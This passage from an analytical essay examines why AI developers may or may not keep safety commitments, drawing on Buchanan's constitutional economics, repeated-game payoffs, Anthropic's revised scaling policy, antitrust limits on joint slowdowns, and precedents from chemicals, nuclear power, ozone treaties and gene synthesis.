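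*Stability of the liberal order, moral learning, and constitutional choice* (Dold and Petersen, 2021) expresses Brennan and Buchanan's idea as a formula that provides a good reply to the charge of inconsistency. In the formula, a person's satisfaction is the value of her own advantage plus θ times the value she places on the public good. The number θ measures how strongly she is morally motivated, much like the weight in the developer example. Consistent with the symmetry argument, θ can be the same whether she is trading, serving as an official or choosing rules. She may still behave differently in each role, because acting on public spirit requires her to give up less of her own advantage in some roles than in others.

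This reply preserves symmetry by dropping the assumption that anyone is purely selfish. A developer that gives outsiders' welfare a weight of 3 per cent will propose the rule, but it should also take cheap precautions without one. If a test costs it 1 and spares outsiders a harm of 50, it values that benefit at 1.5 and should run the test. Likewise, an official with a small θ will sometimes do the right thing when she has little to lose by it. Economists who accept the formula can still reject the model of the benevolent despot, but they can no longer assume that every official is purely selfish when they predict what she will do.

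Outsiders can also check a company's motives by looking at whether it takes cheap precautions. A developer that says it is lobbying for a costly rule out of concern for the public, but skips cheap tests that prevent a lot of harm, probably has some other reason for lobbying. The check works only for cheap precautions, so it would be unfair to call a company insincere for refusing to stop development while its rivals continue.

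Brennan's work on voting gave him a further doubt. A single voter has almost no chance of deciding a large election, so she can vote against her own interests with almost no expected loss. He called this a "veil of insignificance". It applies to both everyday elections and votes on a constitution, which weakens the contrast Buchanan drew between them. People may also vote to "cheer" for something, such as trial by jury, even if it would not give them better results, so public-spirited voters may support rules that merely sound good.

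A serious worry about a referendum on AI is that people could vote to show support for safety or progress without studying the bill. This applies less to a frontier developer, which has a reason to find out what the bill would do because its support could decide whether the bill passes. But the developer also has a reason to protect its profits.

Other writers have tried to explain the contrast between Buchanan's optimism about choosing rules and his pessimism about politics under them. Peter Boettke, writing for Liberty Matters (2013), said that Buchanan "waffles back and forth" between seeing people as predictable maximisers and seeing them as trying to discover who they want to become. Boettke and Lemke, in *Constitutional Hopes and Post-Constitutional Fears*, find less tension than first appears, and draw on Friedrich Hayek and on Elinor and Vincent Ostrom to reconcile deliberate design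 with gradual evolution. The formula with θ is a simpler defence, but it does not explain where θ comes from.

### Learning a constitutional attitude

Buchanan called the missing motive a "constitutional attitude", which Dold and Petersen define as a sense of responsibility to take part in choosing the rules. A person can obey every law and still lack it. A developer with this attitude would ask what the industry's rules ought to be, as well as what they currently allow.

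In *Beyond Pragmatism*, Buchanan wrote that the reform he wanted "lies first of all in attitudes". He thought American politics had added one programme to another without considering the system as a whole, and that people needed a "conversion" to a new idea of society. His model was Adam Smith, who, with his allies, persuaded people of a general principle instead of attacking trade restrictions one at a time. Britain adopted most of their proposals over half a century. Buchanan also thought it "folly" to expect everyone to change morally. He hoped scholars would first learn to think differently about rules, and that a frustrated public might follow them.

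Ten years later, Brennan and Buchanan called this hope a new "civic religion". They wanted it to revive the eighteenth century's scepticism about politics and draw people's attention to the rules that restrain governments. Someone campaigning for an AI safety law could use their explanation of why a shared norm matters, but the norm they proposed would be awkward for the campaign. A law that lets the government block a model gives officials more power, and a believer in this civic religion would want strict limits on how officials use it.

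Buchanan was not entirely consistent about whether individuals have a duty to improve the rules. He opened *Beyond Pragmatism* with a passage by his teacher, Frank Knight, who could make no sense of an individual's duty to improve society and thought that people who claimed one were showing conceit and a love of power. In 1989, however, Buchanan wrote that every citizen has "an ethical obligation" to join a continuing discussion of the rules, in a passage that Dold and Petersen quote. The two positions are closer than they look, because Knight objected to one person shaping others as a potter shapes clay, and Buchanan was asking people to deliberate as equals. A developer that publishes a draft law for debate could satisfy both men, while one that settles the text privately with officials would look more like Knight's potter.

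Dold and Petersen's main objection is that Buchanan never explains how people acquire this constitutional attitude, though he offers some hints. Education can help people imagine better versions of themselves, and someone who makes rules for her own life may start to think about rules for society. He also preferred to move power from central to local government, because people are more likely to contribute to the public good when they deal with fewer others. And he and Brennan thought that reform is easier in countries whose citizens have long had a constitutional attitude. This is plausible, but it doesn't help a country or an industry where people don't have that attitude yet.

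According to Dold and Petersen, Buchanan concentrates on what people can imagine and says too little about what motivates them. He treats character as something a person deliberately makes, although families, communities and institutions shape her idea of what a better person would be. They propose adding a theory of virtue derived from Aristotle, in which people learn by practice to judge whether they have good reasons to act on their desires, and institutions can strengthen or weaken this ability. They argue that citizens develop a stronger constitutional attitude when legislators treat them as moral subjects, let them discuss public questions and give them formal ways to take part.

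Their account also makes a person's θ depend on what she expects of others. If every developer gives outsiders the weight it expects its rivals to give them, a shared expectation of 3 per cent sustains itself, but so does a shared expectation of zero. A firm that believes its rivals care nothing for outsiders may then stop caring about them too, even if that belief was initially wrong.

Carden, Caskey and Kessler discuss Buchanan's advice to "pay the preacher" in *Going Far by Going Together*. By this he meant supporting the institutions that teach people ethics, as one way to supply shared norms. This is sensible advice, but teaching ethics is itself a public good. It benefits everyone who deals with the people taught, so a selfish person would rather let somebody else pay for it.

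## What keeps a firm to a rule after it has agreed?

A developer that campaigned for a safety rule and signed it may still do best by breaking it. Viktor Vanberg and Buchanan explained why in *Rational Choice and Moral Order* (1988) by distinguishing a person's constitutional interest in having a rule in force for everyone, herself included, from her compliance interest in obeying it. A driver can sincerely want a speed limit on her street and still speed when she is late for work.

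In the two-firm race, both firms have an interest in adopting a rule that requires care (a constitutional interest). But without a penalty, neither has an interest in following it (a compliance interest), because each earns more by rushing.

Vanberg and Buchanan thought this gap was easier to close for some rules than for others. Someone who breaks a promise hurts a particular partner, who can refuse to deal with her again. Littering hurts everybody a little, and nobody can keep the litterer off the streets that other people keep clean. AI safety rules are mostly like the rule against littering. A developer that skips tests spreads the risk over everyone, and its rivals cannot stop it from benefiting from the public trust in AI that their own care creates.

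### Playing the same game again

Suppose the firms run the race once for each generation of models. Both are careful until one rushes, and then both rush in every later round. Let *T* be the payoff from rushing alone, *R* the payoff when both are careful and *P* the payoff when both rush. Let *w* be the weight a firm puts on the next round compared with this one.

A firm that always complies gets *R* in every round, which is worth *R*/(1 − *w*) in total. A firm that breaks the rule gets *T* once and *P* from then on, worth *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*). Complying is at least as good when

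*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

In the two-firm race, with payoffs of 14, 10 and 4, the firm needs a weight of at least 0.40 (4/10). If the payoff from rushing alone rises to 18, the minimum weight rises to about 0.57 (8/14).

The weight a firm gives the next round depends on its patience and on how likely it thinks that round is. A firm that has a discount factor of 0.95 and sees a 50 per cent chance that the contest continues gives the next round a weight of 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475.

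| Payoff from rushing alone | Weight needed | Value of complying | Value of breaking the rule | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.40 | 19.0 | 17.6 | Complies |
| 18 | 0.57 | 19.0 | 21.6 | Breaks the rule |

AI developers may be moving towards the bottom row. If a new model can do much of the work of building its successor, a head start of a few months is worth more, which raises *T*. That head start may also decide the race, which makes another round less likely.

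Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. If the rival needs two rounds to notice a breach, the cheating firm collects *T* twice, and it keeps to the rule only if the square of *w* is at least 0.40, which requires a weight of about 0.63. A firm with a weight of 0.475 therefore cheats even when rushing alone brings only 14. Inspections that reveal breaches quickly can keep less patient firms to the rule.

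The threat of punishment has drawbacks. A firm punishes its rival by rushing, which endangers the public as well as the rival. Both firms would also gain by forgiving a breach and starting again, and a firm that foresees this has less reason to fear punishment. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each firm expects the other to rush in every round, both do best to rush every time, however patient they are.

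### Rules with nobody above them

National constitutions have a similar problem, because no higher authority can punish the government. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) that a ruler keeps to limits when citizens can coordinate against a breach.

His reasoning also fits a pact between one large developer and two small ones. Suppose a breach by the large firm would cost each small firm 3. Each can protest at a cost of 1, but the large firm backs down only if both protest. Then each loses 1, while a firm that protests alone loses 4. So each will protest only if it expects the other to, and a large firm that expects both to protest has a selfish reason to comply. But joint protest saves each small firm only 2, so the large firm could pay one of them more than that to stay quiet, and the other could not stop the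 breach alone.

Clear wording helps keep two firms to a rule because each can recognise a breach and know that the other recognises it too. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it rated the model's cybersecurity capability high. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that, under OpenAI's own framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. Two outside critics disagreed, but no independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

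Weingast and the economist Douglass North had earlier used England to show how a bargain can enforce itself. The political economist Andy Hall summarises their account in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026). Before 1688 the Crown often changed the terms of its loans, so lenders charged it more. Afterwards it needed Parliament's consent to change them. Parliament could credibly threaten to remove a king who broke the bargain, and it funded his government if he kept it. An AI pact has no obvious equivalent to that funding, although a government could reserve its contracts for developers that comply.

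Russell Hardin, a political philosopher, argued in *Liberalism, Constitutionalism, and Democracy* (1999) that a constitution, unlike a contract, doesn't depend on an outside enforcer. It lasts because people have organised their lives around it and would find it hard to coordinate a switch, much as drivers keep to one side of the road. His argument could well explain why a developer would stick to a common format for safety tests, since a firm that drops the format alone mainly hurts itself once customers and insurers rely on it. The argument doesn't explain why a firm would keep to a waiting period, because a firm gains by going ahead while the others wait.

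### Who pays for the monitoring?

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that users of the successful ones monitored each other or appointed monitors who answered to them. They usually punished a first offence lightly and repeated offences more severely.

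Monitoring is itself a public good. A firm can follow a rule fully and still free ride by leaving others to catch violators. Some of the communities Ostrom studied solved this by making monitoring easy or profitable. Where farmers take turns drawing water, the next farmer is waiting at the channel and can see whether the one before is taking too long. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined people for grazing too many cows kept half of the fine.

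AI developers cannot watch each other this way, because training happens inside guarded data centres. They have to pay someone to inspect, and an inspector whose income depends on the firm may not look very hard. A public inspector's incentives can also be poor. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models regulators and journalists as self-interested too. Its regulator earns more when people adopt AI, for example through taxes on sales, but has to pay for effective inspection. If journalists investigate the developers and find them all safe, the regulator earns the same whether or not it inspects, so it saves the money. If the journalists investigate the regulator instead, and people avoid AI when they learn that the regulator is lax, it has a selfish reason to inspect. In the model, what journalists gain from a reputation for accuracy has to cover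 the cost of their work.

Light first penalties suit an industry in which firms make mistakes. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after the deadline in its own safety policy. If rivals had responded by rushing from then on, a trivial lapse would have ended all cooperation. A warning followed by rising penalties would have given the firms a chance to recover. It might also have discouraged Anthropic from responding as it did, by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic says the longer interval avoids rushed testing. That may be right, but a firm that writes its own rule can easily choose to loosen it.

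Courts and regulators can support repeated play as well as replace it. If the firms raced only once, deterring the firm with a weight of 0.475, which could get 18 by rushing alone, would take an expected penalty of more than 8. In the repeated race, an expected penalty of 3 for breaking a working rule is enough, because it cuts the payoff from cheating to 15 and the weight needed to 5/11, or about 0.45. So a fairly weak authority can still be useful, as long as firms have something to lose if the rule collapses. However, California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Gallagher compares this with Anthropic's reported revenue of nearly $20 billion a year, a rate at which the company would take in $1 million in under half an hour.

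### Commitments that firms choose to enter

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) combines several of these ideas in a model of an AI race. A firm can refuse to make a commitment, but if it commits and then cheats, someone can punish it. The paper's "voluntary commitment" is therefore closer to a contract than to a policy that a firm can withdraw.

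Two firms compete in a race that takes a careful firm 100 steps to finish. The winner gets a prize of 10,000, which the firms share if they finish together. A careful firm moves at speed 1 and pays 1 per round for precautions, while an unsafe firm moves at speed 1.5 and pays nothing. With some probability, an unsafe firm suffers a disaster and loses all its gains.

If the probability of disaster is 50 per cent, two careful firms earn about 50 each per round from the prize, and two unsafe firms earn 37.5 each. An unsafe firm facing a careful one earns 75, and the careful firm gets none of the prize. This is the same dilemma as in the two-firm race. These figures leave out the cost of precautions and a small income the firms share along the way.

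Before racing, the firms can commit to being careful, but the commitment takes effect only if both agree. Each firm follows one of five strategies.

| Strategy | Commits? | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Is careful if the other firm commits, otherwise unsafe; punishes a partner that cheats |
| Non-punishing committer | Yes | Does the same, but leaves the punishing to others |
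| Cheat | Yes | Is always unsafe |
| Careful outsider | No | Is always careful |
| Open risk-taker | No | Is always unsafe |

Punishment slows both the cheat and the punisher. Efficient punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. Inefficient punishment slows the cheat by the same amount but cuts the punisher's speed to 0.

Han and colleagues then simulate a population of 100 firms that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more and occasionally try another at random. At these speeds, careful firms do better as a group when the chance of disaster is above 33 per cent, but without commitments or punishment, firms drift towards unsafe development until that chance reaches about 78 per cent. In the lower part of this range, punishers become the most common type. As the danger rises further, careful firms outside the agreement replace them, because caution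 is then profitable without an agreement. Cheats can survive if punishment is inefficient. The results are similar when an institution does the punishing, though the model leaves out the cost of running the institution.

Commitment succeeds because committed firms are careful only when the other firm is too. When the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, a firm that openly takes risks would earn 75 against one that was always careful. It earns only 37.5 against a committed firm that punishes it by being unsafe as well. Two of these committed firms earn 50 each when they meet.

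When the chance of disaster is below 33 per cent, open risk-takers dominate. Han and colleagues count this as a good result because punishing every unsafe firm would hold back useful innovation, but they include only the firms' own payoffs. At a 30 per cent chance of disaster, two unsafe firms earn 52.5 each per round and two careful firms earn 50 each, so the unsafe pair earns 5 more in total. If their rushing also caused outsiders more than 5 in expected harm per round, society would be better off if both firms were careful, yet they would still refuse to commit. The claim that voluntary commitments produce good outcomes in every case therefore holds only if the firms bear all the harm themselves.

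### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic first published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. In version 2.2 (May 2025), it still promised that, regardless of what other developers did, it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and blamed a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet.

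In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. It had hoped that seeing a model cross a set level of capability would persuade companies and governments to act, but the tests proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not yet prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available. American politics had also turned against regulation. Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company, because protecting a model from the most capable states would probably require help from national security agencies.

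Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals, which it describes as public but not hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model and no competitor is close, it will wait for a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it believes its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until it matches them.

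The promise to match careful competitors resembles the punisher's rule of being careful only with firms that are careful too, but it is much harder to trigger because it requires evidence about every relevant rival. If each of four rivals independently has an 80 per cent chance of providing that evidence, all four will do so only about 41 per cent of the time. Neither promise covers a close race with one careless rival, and Amodei says that American frontier developers are usually only months apart. By July, Anthropic had also stated in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which leaves the decision with the company.

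Gallagher considers the change a predictable result of letting companies write and judge their own rules. She quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. She also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

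The critics and Anthropic both think that competition makes it very hard for a firm to keep a promise its rivals haven't made. Anthropic kept its policy while that was manageable. By its own account, it put the safeguards for the third of its safety levels in place at reasonable cost in May 2025, then rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels. A selfish firm would do this, but so would a sincere one that believed pausing alone would make the world less safe.

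In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI thinks that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but it worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic's later conduct complicates the selfish reading. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety projects and delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company evidently didn't need its old pledge to wait six weeks, but a pledge matters most when waiting would cost far more than that. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes how Amodei answered a critic whose complaints included the dropped pledge by listing other costly choices,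 such as not selling to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these choices were costly, though he thinks circumstances forced some of them. Past sacrifices are some evidence of character, but they don't let rivals hold the company to future ones.

Hall objects to this kind of arrangement in general, though he is writing about Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave, rather than the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the constitution, and can rewrite it at any time. Hall compares the company to Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose enlightened reforms did not bind his successors. His criticism also applies to the scaling policy. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body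 that should eventually choose most of the directors. An update in April gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This is a real check, but the board still decides what the policy says.

Hall proposes an external board of five to seven members that could delay any release by 90 days. Anthropic could not, on its own, dismiss the board or rewrite its powers. He also suggests that a company could promise to accept outside review with the power to halt its work, once OpenAI and Google DeepMind had accepted the same kind of review. That promise would meet Anthropic's objection to acting alone, and it would be harder to abandon than version 3.0 because somebody outside the company would decide whether the conditions applied.

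### Can rivals lawfully agree to slow down?

A developer that will slow down only if its rivals do needs an agreement with them, and American antitrust law may forbid one. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a joint slowdown could count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute. An existing law that shelters joint research offers only partial protection. Courts will not enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law, so if the agreement did, only the firms' repeated dealings with each other would hold them to it.

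Sharing information about dangers carries much less legal risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement by the federal antitrust agencies that companies could generally exchange technical details of cyber threats. That statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Officials have been sceptical of a broader exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern.

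The developers disagree about how much the law obstructs them. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver in September, but Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks and saw no need for one, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports. Those talks seem to have concerned safety measures rather than a joint slowdown, so both men could be right. Uncertainty about the law can also deter lawful cooperation. Just Security reports that company lawyers don't let researchers contact their counterparts at other developers about security because the law is too unclear. If firms can't talk, they take longer to learn that a rival has broken a rule, and the longer that takes, the more they must value the future for keeping the rule to be in their interest.

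Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July 2026 to reduce this uncertainty. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), it would let AI companies share threat information and coordinate defences in good faith, while keeping the bans on price-fixing and monopolisation. The threats include loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological attacks, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data.

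According to a summary by PRIA, a service that tracks legislation, the bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit AI if they notified the Justice Department in writing, and courts could stop conduct that harmed competition or increased security risks. If so, the bill could make a joint slowdown lawful as well as joint defence. By mid-September the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Bloomberg and relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*.

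Being allowed to agree on a rule would not give any firm an interest in following it. The developers would still have to write penalties into their agreement and pay someone to find breaches, and a rival that never signed could carry on as before.

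## What happened when other industries bound themselves?

Companies in several other industries have accepted safety rules after an accident or a scientific discovery threatened the whole industry. American chemical companies wrote a code with no penalties for breaking it, nuclear power companies set up an inspectorate that relied on embarrassing their chief executives, and the makers of ozone-depleting chemicals came under a treaty.

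### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the accident harmed careful firms too. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade association codes, finds that associations regulate their members' environmental practices only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

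The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, proposed the industry's response, a programme called Responsible Care. From 1989, the association's members, about 180 firms that made most of the industry's output, had to adopt the programme to remain members. Its six codes contained over 100 practices but no limits on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste, but a plan to use less office paper could have met this requirement, because the company chose how much to cut and by what means.

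Nobody punished breaches, and one of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

King and Lenox measured the results at 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, using the toxic emissions that American factories reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its actual emissions differed from the prediction.

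Large, well-known companies that depended heavily on chemicals were more likely to join, as one would expect of firms with a lot of reputation to lose. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to join. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership helped. Members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, so the evidence that membership made things worse is weak.

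The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have led critics to focus on non-members. They also warn that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

Later work made the programme look worse on pollution but better on accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using a method meant to separate the effect of membership from differences between the firms that joined and those that didn't. They found that membership raised pollution intensity by about 15 per cent. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they found that membership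 made accidents less likely. An accident can kill a company's own workers and stop production, so a self-interested firm already has a strong reason to use good advice on preventing one. It has less reason to cut emissions that mainly harm other people.

Polluting firms could gain a respectable label by joining a programme that expelled nobody. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003), Lenox summarises his and Nash's comparison of four trade association programmes, covering more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier firms tended to join one programme and cleaner firms another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had expelled members for breaking the rules. Lenox infers that the threat of expulsion deterred polluters from joining, but four programmes are too few to rule out other explanations.

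Lenox also thinks the programme would probably have collapsed if leading firms such as Dow and DuPont had left. These firms depended so much on the industry's reputation that they gained from the programme even though others took advantage of it, much like the largest member of Olson's privileged group.

The programme did help the companies themselves. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), examined 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000, all far smaller than Bhopal. For five days after each one, they tracked the share prices of other firms with chemical operations. The table shows the loss after an average accident for a firm in the same line of business.

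| Period | Fall in the other firm's share price |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

An accident at another firm cost a company worth $10 billion about $30 million before Bhopal and $110 million after it. Once the programme began, accidents at member firms did less harm to the rest of the industry, including firms that had not joined. Barnett and King think members achieved this by opening their plants to visitors and responding together when something went wrong. They found no sign that the harm fell because investors had forgotten Bhopal.

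So firms that wanted to protect a shared reputation succeeded without cutting pollution any faster. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who overfish reduce their own future catch, but a trade association can protect its members by changing public opinion. Once investors were calmer, each company also had less reason to worry about whether the others were safe.

The association eventually required every member to get outside certification, starting in 2005. It had already announced third-party verification for a new security programme by 2002, according to its reply to critics quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect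 on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. A likely reason is that certifiers confirm that a company has a proper management system but do not require it to pollute less.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. It gives no comparison with non-members, so the figure is little help in judging the programme.

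### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Shares in electric utilities fell across the industry, and the companies realised that an accident at a badly run plant could close well-run ones too. Barnett and King quote the founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as saying, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards, and the utilities founded INPO before the end of the year. Joseph Rees gives the main account of how INPO worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), and considers it a success.

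INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes staff from other utilities, who watch the operators at work, and INPO then grades the plant. It does not publish the grades, but it shares them with the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting. An executive whose plant has done badly has to face colleagues whose own businesses could suffer as a result. The grades also affect a plant's insurance premiums. The insurer is a mutual company owned by the utilities, so each bears part of the cost of another's accident.

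The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, can fine a utility or close its plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and that the commission then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. They borrow Rees's description of the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

Embarrassment did not always get owners to fix their plants. In 1987, the commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. The owner's top executives left the following year, after INPO had complained to the company's board. INPO could use the closure to demand changes it had failed to get on its own.

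By INPO's own figures, a typical American reactor in the early 1980s produced about 60 per cent of its potential output and had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By around 2010, it produced over 90 per cent and usually went a whole year without one. These figures are weaker evidence about INPO's effect than the chemical studies are about Responsible Care's, because every American utility with a reactor belonged to INPO and researchers can't compare members with non-members. The commission also tightened its own rules after the accident, and in the 1990s deregulated electricity markets gave owners a stronger reason to keep their reactors running.

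Inspectors also missed serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over several years, and neither INPO nor the commission had spotted it.

King and Lenox give two more reasons why INPO may have done better than Responsible Care: the industry had fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them. Most utilities in the 1980s were the only supplier in their area, so they could close a reactor for repairs without losing customers to a rival and share safety lessons without helping a competitor. In terms of the two-firm race, a utility gained little extra by rushing alone, so the condition for keeping to a rule in repeated play was easy to meet.

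### Ozone: why did DuPont change its mind?

DuPont introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1930s as safer refrigerants than ammonia, and companies later used them in spray cans and foam. In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont later said in a position statement that it had opposed further regulation in the late 1970s and early 1980s because any damage would be gradual, which left time to wait for better science.

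The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while most other countries did much less. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986, DuPont and an industry group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, came out in favour of international limits. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which governments rather than companies had proposed, required roughly a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1999. In early March 1988, DuPont still said that the evidence did not call for dramatic reductions. Later that month, it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

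DuPont attributes its decision to phase out CFCs to science. In testimony to Congress in 2007, it said it had made the decision "voluntarily and unilaterally" after an international scientific panel reported in 1988, more than two years before governments agreed to a full phase-out. The dates support this account of the 1988 decision, since the company reversed itself within days of the panel's report. But that report cannot explain why DuPont had already accepted limits in 1986.

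*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont was pursuing its economic interests, under pressure from the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international rules promised DuPont and a few other producers a market for more profitable chemicals. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* makes the same charge more harshly, claiming that the company always meant to control the market for CFC replacements.

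Suppose, with invented numbers, that a producer earns 10 by selling 100 units of CFCs at a profit of 0.1 each. It also offers a substitute, but this costs much more to make, so nobody buys it while CFCs are on sale. If only this producer gives up CFCs, its customers go to its rivals and it earns nothing. If a treaty makes every producer stop and this one sells 50 units of the substitute at a profit of 1 each, it earns 50. It therefore gains from the treaty even if it doesn't care about the ozone layer.

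Substitutes cannot be the whole explanation, because DuPont didn't have them for every use. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported in March 1988 that DuPont had replacements for some uses, such as food packaging. But the company warned that if others were not ready in time, architects might have to redesign airtight buildings to let in breezes.

Fear of regulation at home best explains why DuPont wanted an international rule. An environmental group had sued to make the Environmental Protection Agency act, and an American law alone would have restricted DuPont while leaving its foreign competitors free. The three explanations fit together fairly well. The threat of a domestic law made a treaty attractive, the prospect of new products made it affordable, and the panel's report probably determined when DuPont gave up CFCs completely. Giving them up also cost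 DuPont less than it appeared to, because the treaty already required the company to halve its production.

Falkner (2005) asks whether corporations had come to dominate international ozone policy. DuPont's influence had limits, since governments agreed to deep cuts while the company was still saying the science did not require them. Other members of the Alliance felt DuPont had betrayed them by abandoning their common position.

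Under the Montreal Protocol, each government enforces the limits on its own companies. Members also ban imports of CFCs from countries that have not joined, which removes much of the advantage of staying out. Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

Scientists can detect cheating by sampling the air. In 2018, they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers.

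### DNA orders: members against non-members

Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly supply someone who wants to build a dangerous virus. In 2009, five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check both their customers and the sequences those customers order. No accident had forced them to act, although a single misuse could have brought harsh regulation on all of them. The consortium says its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

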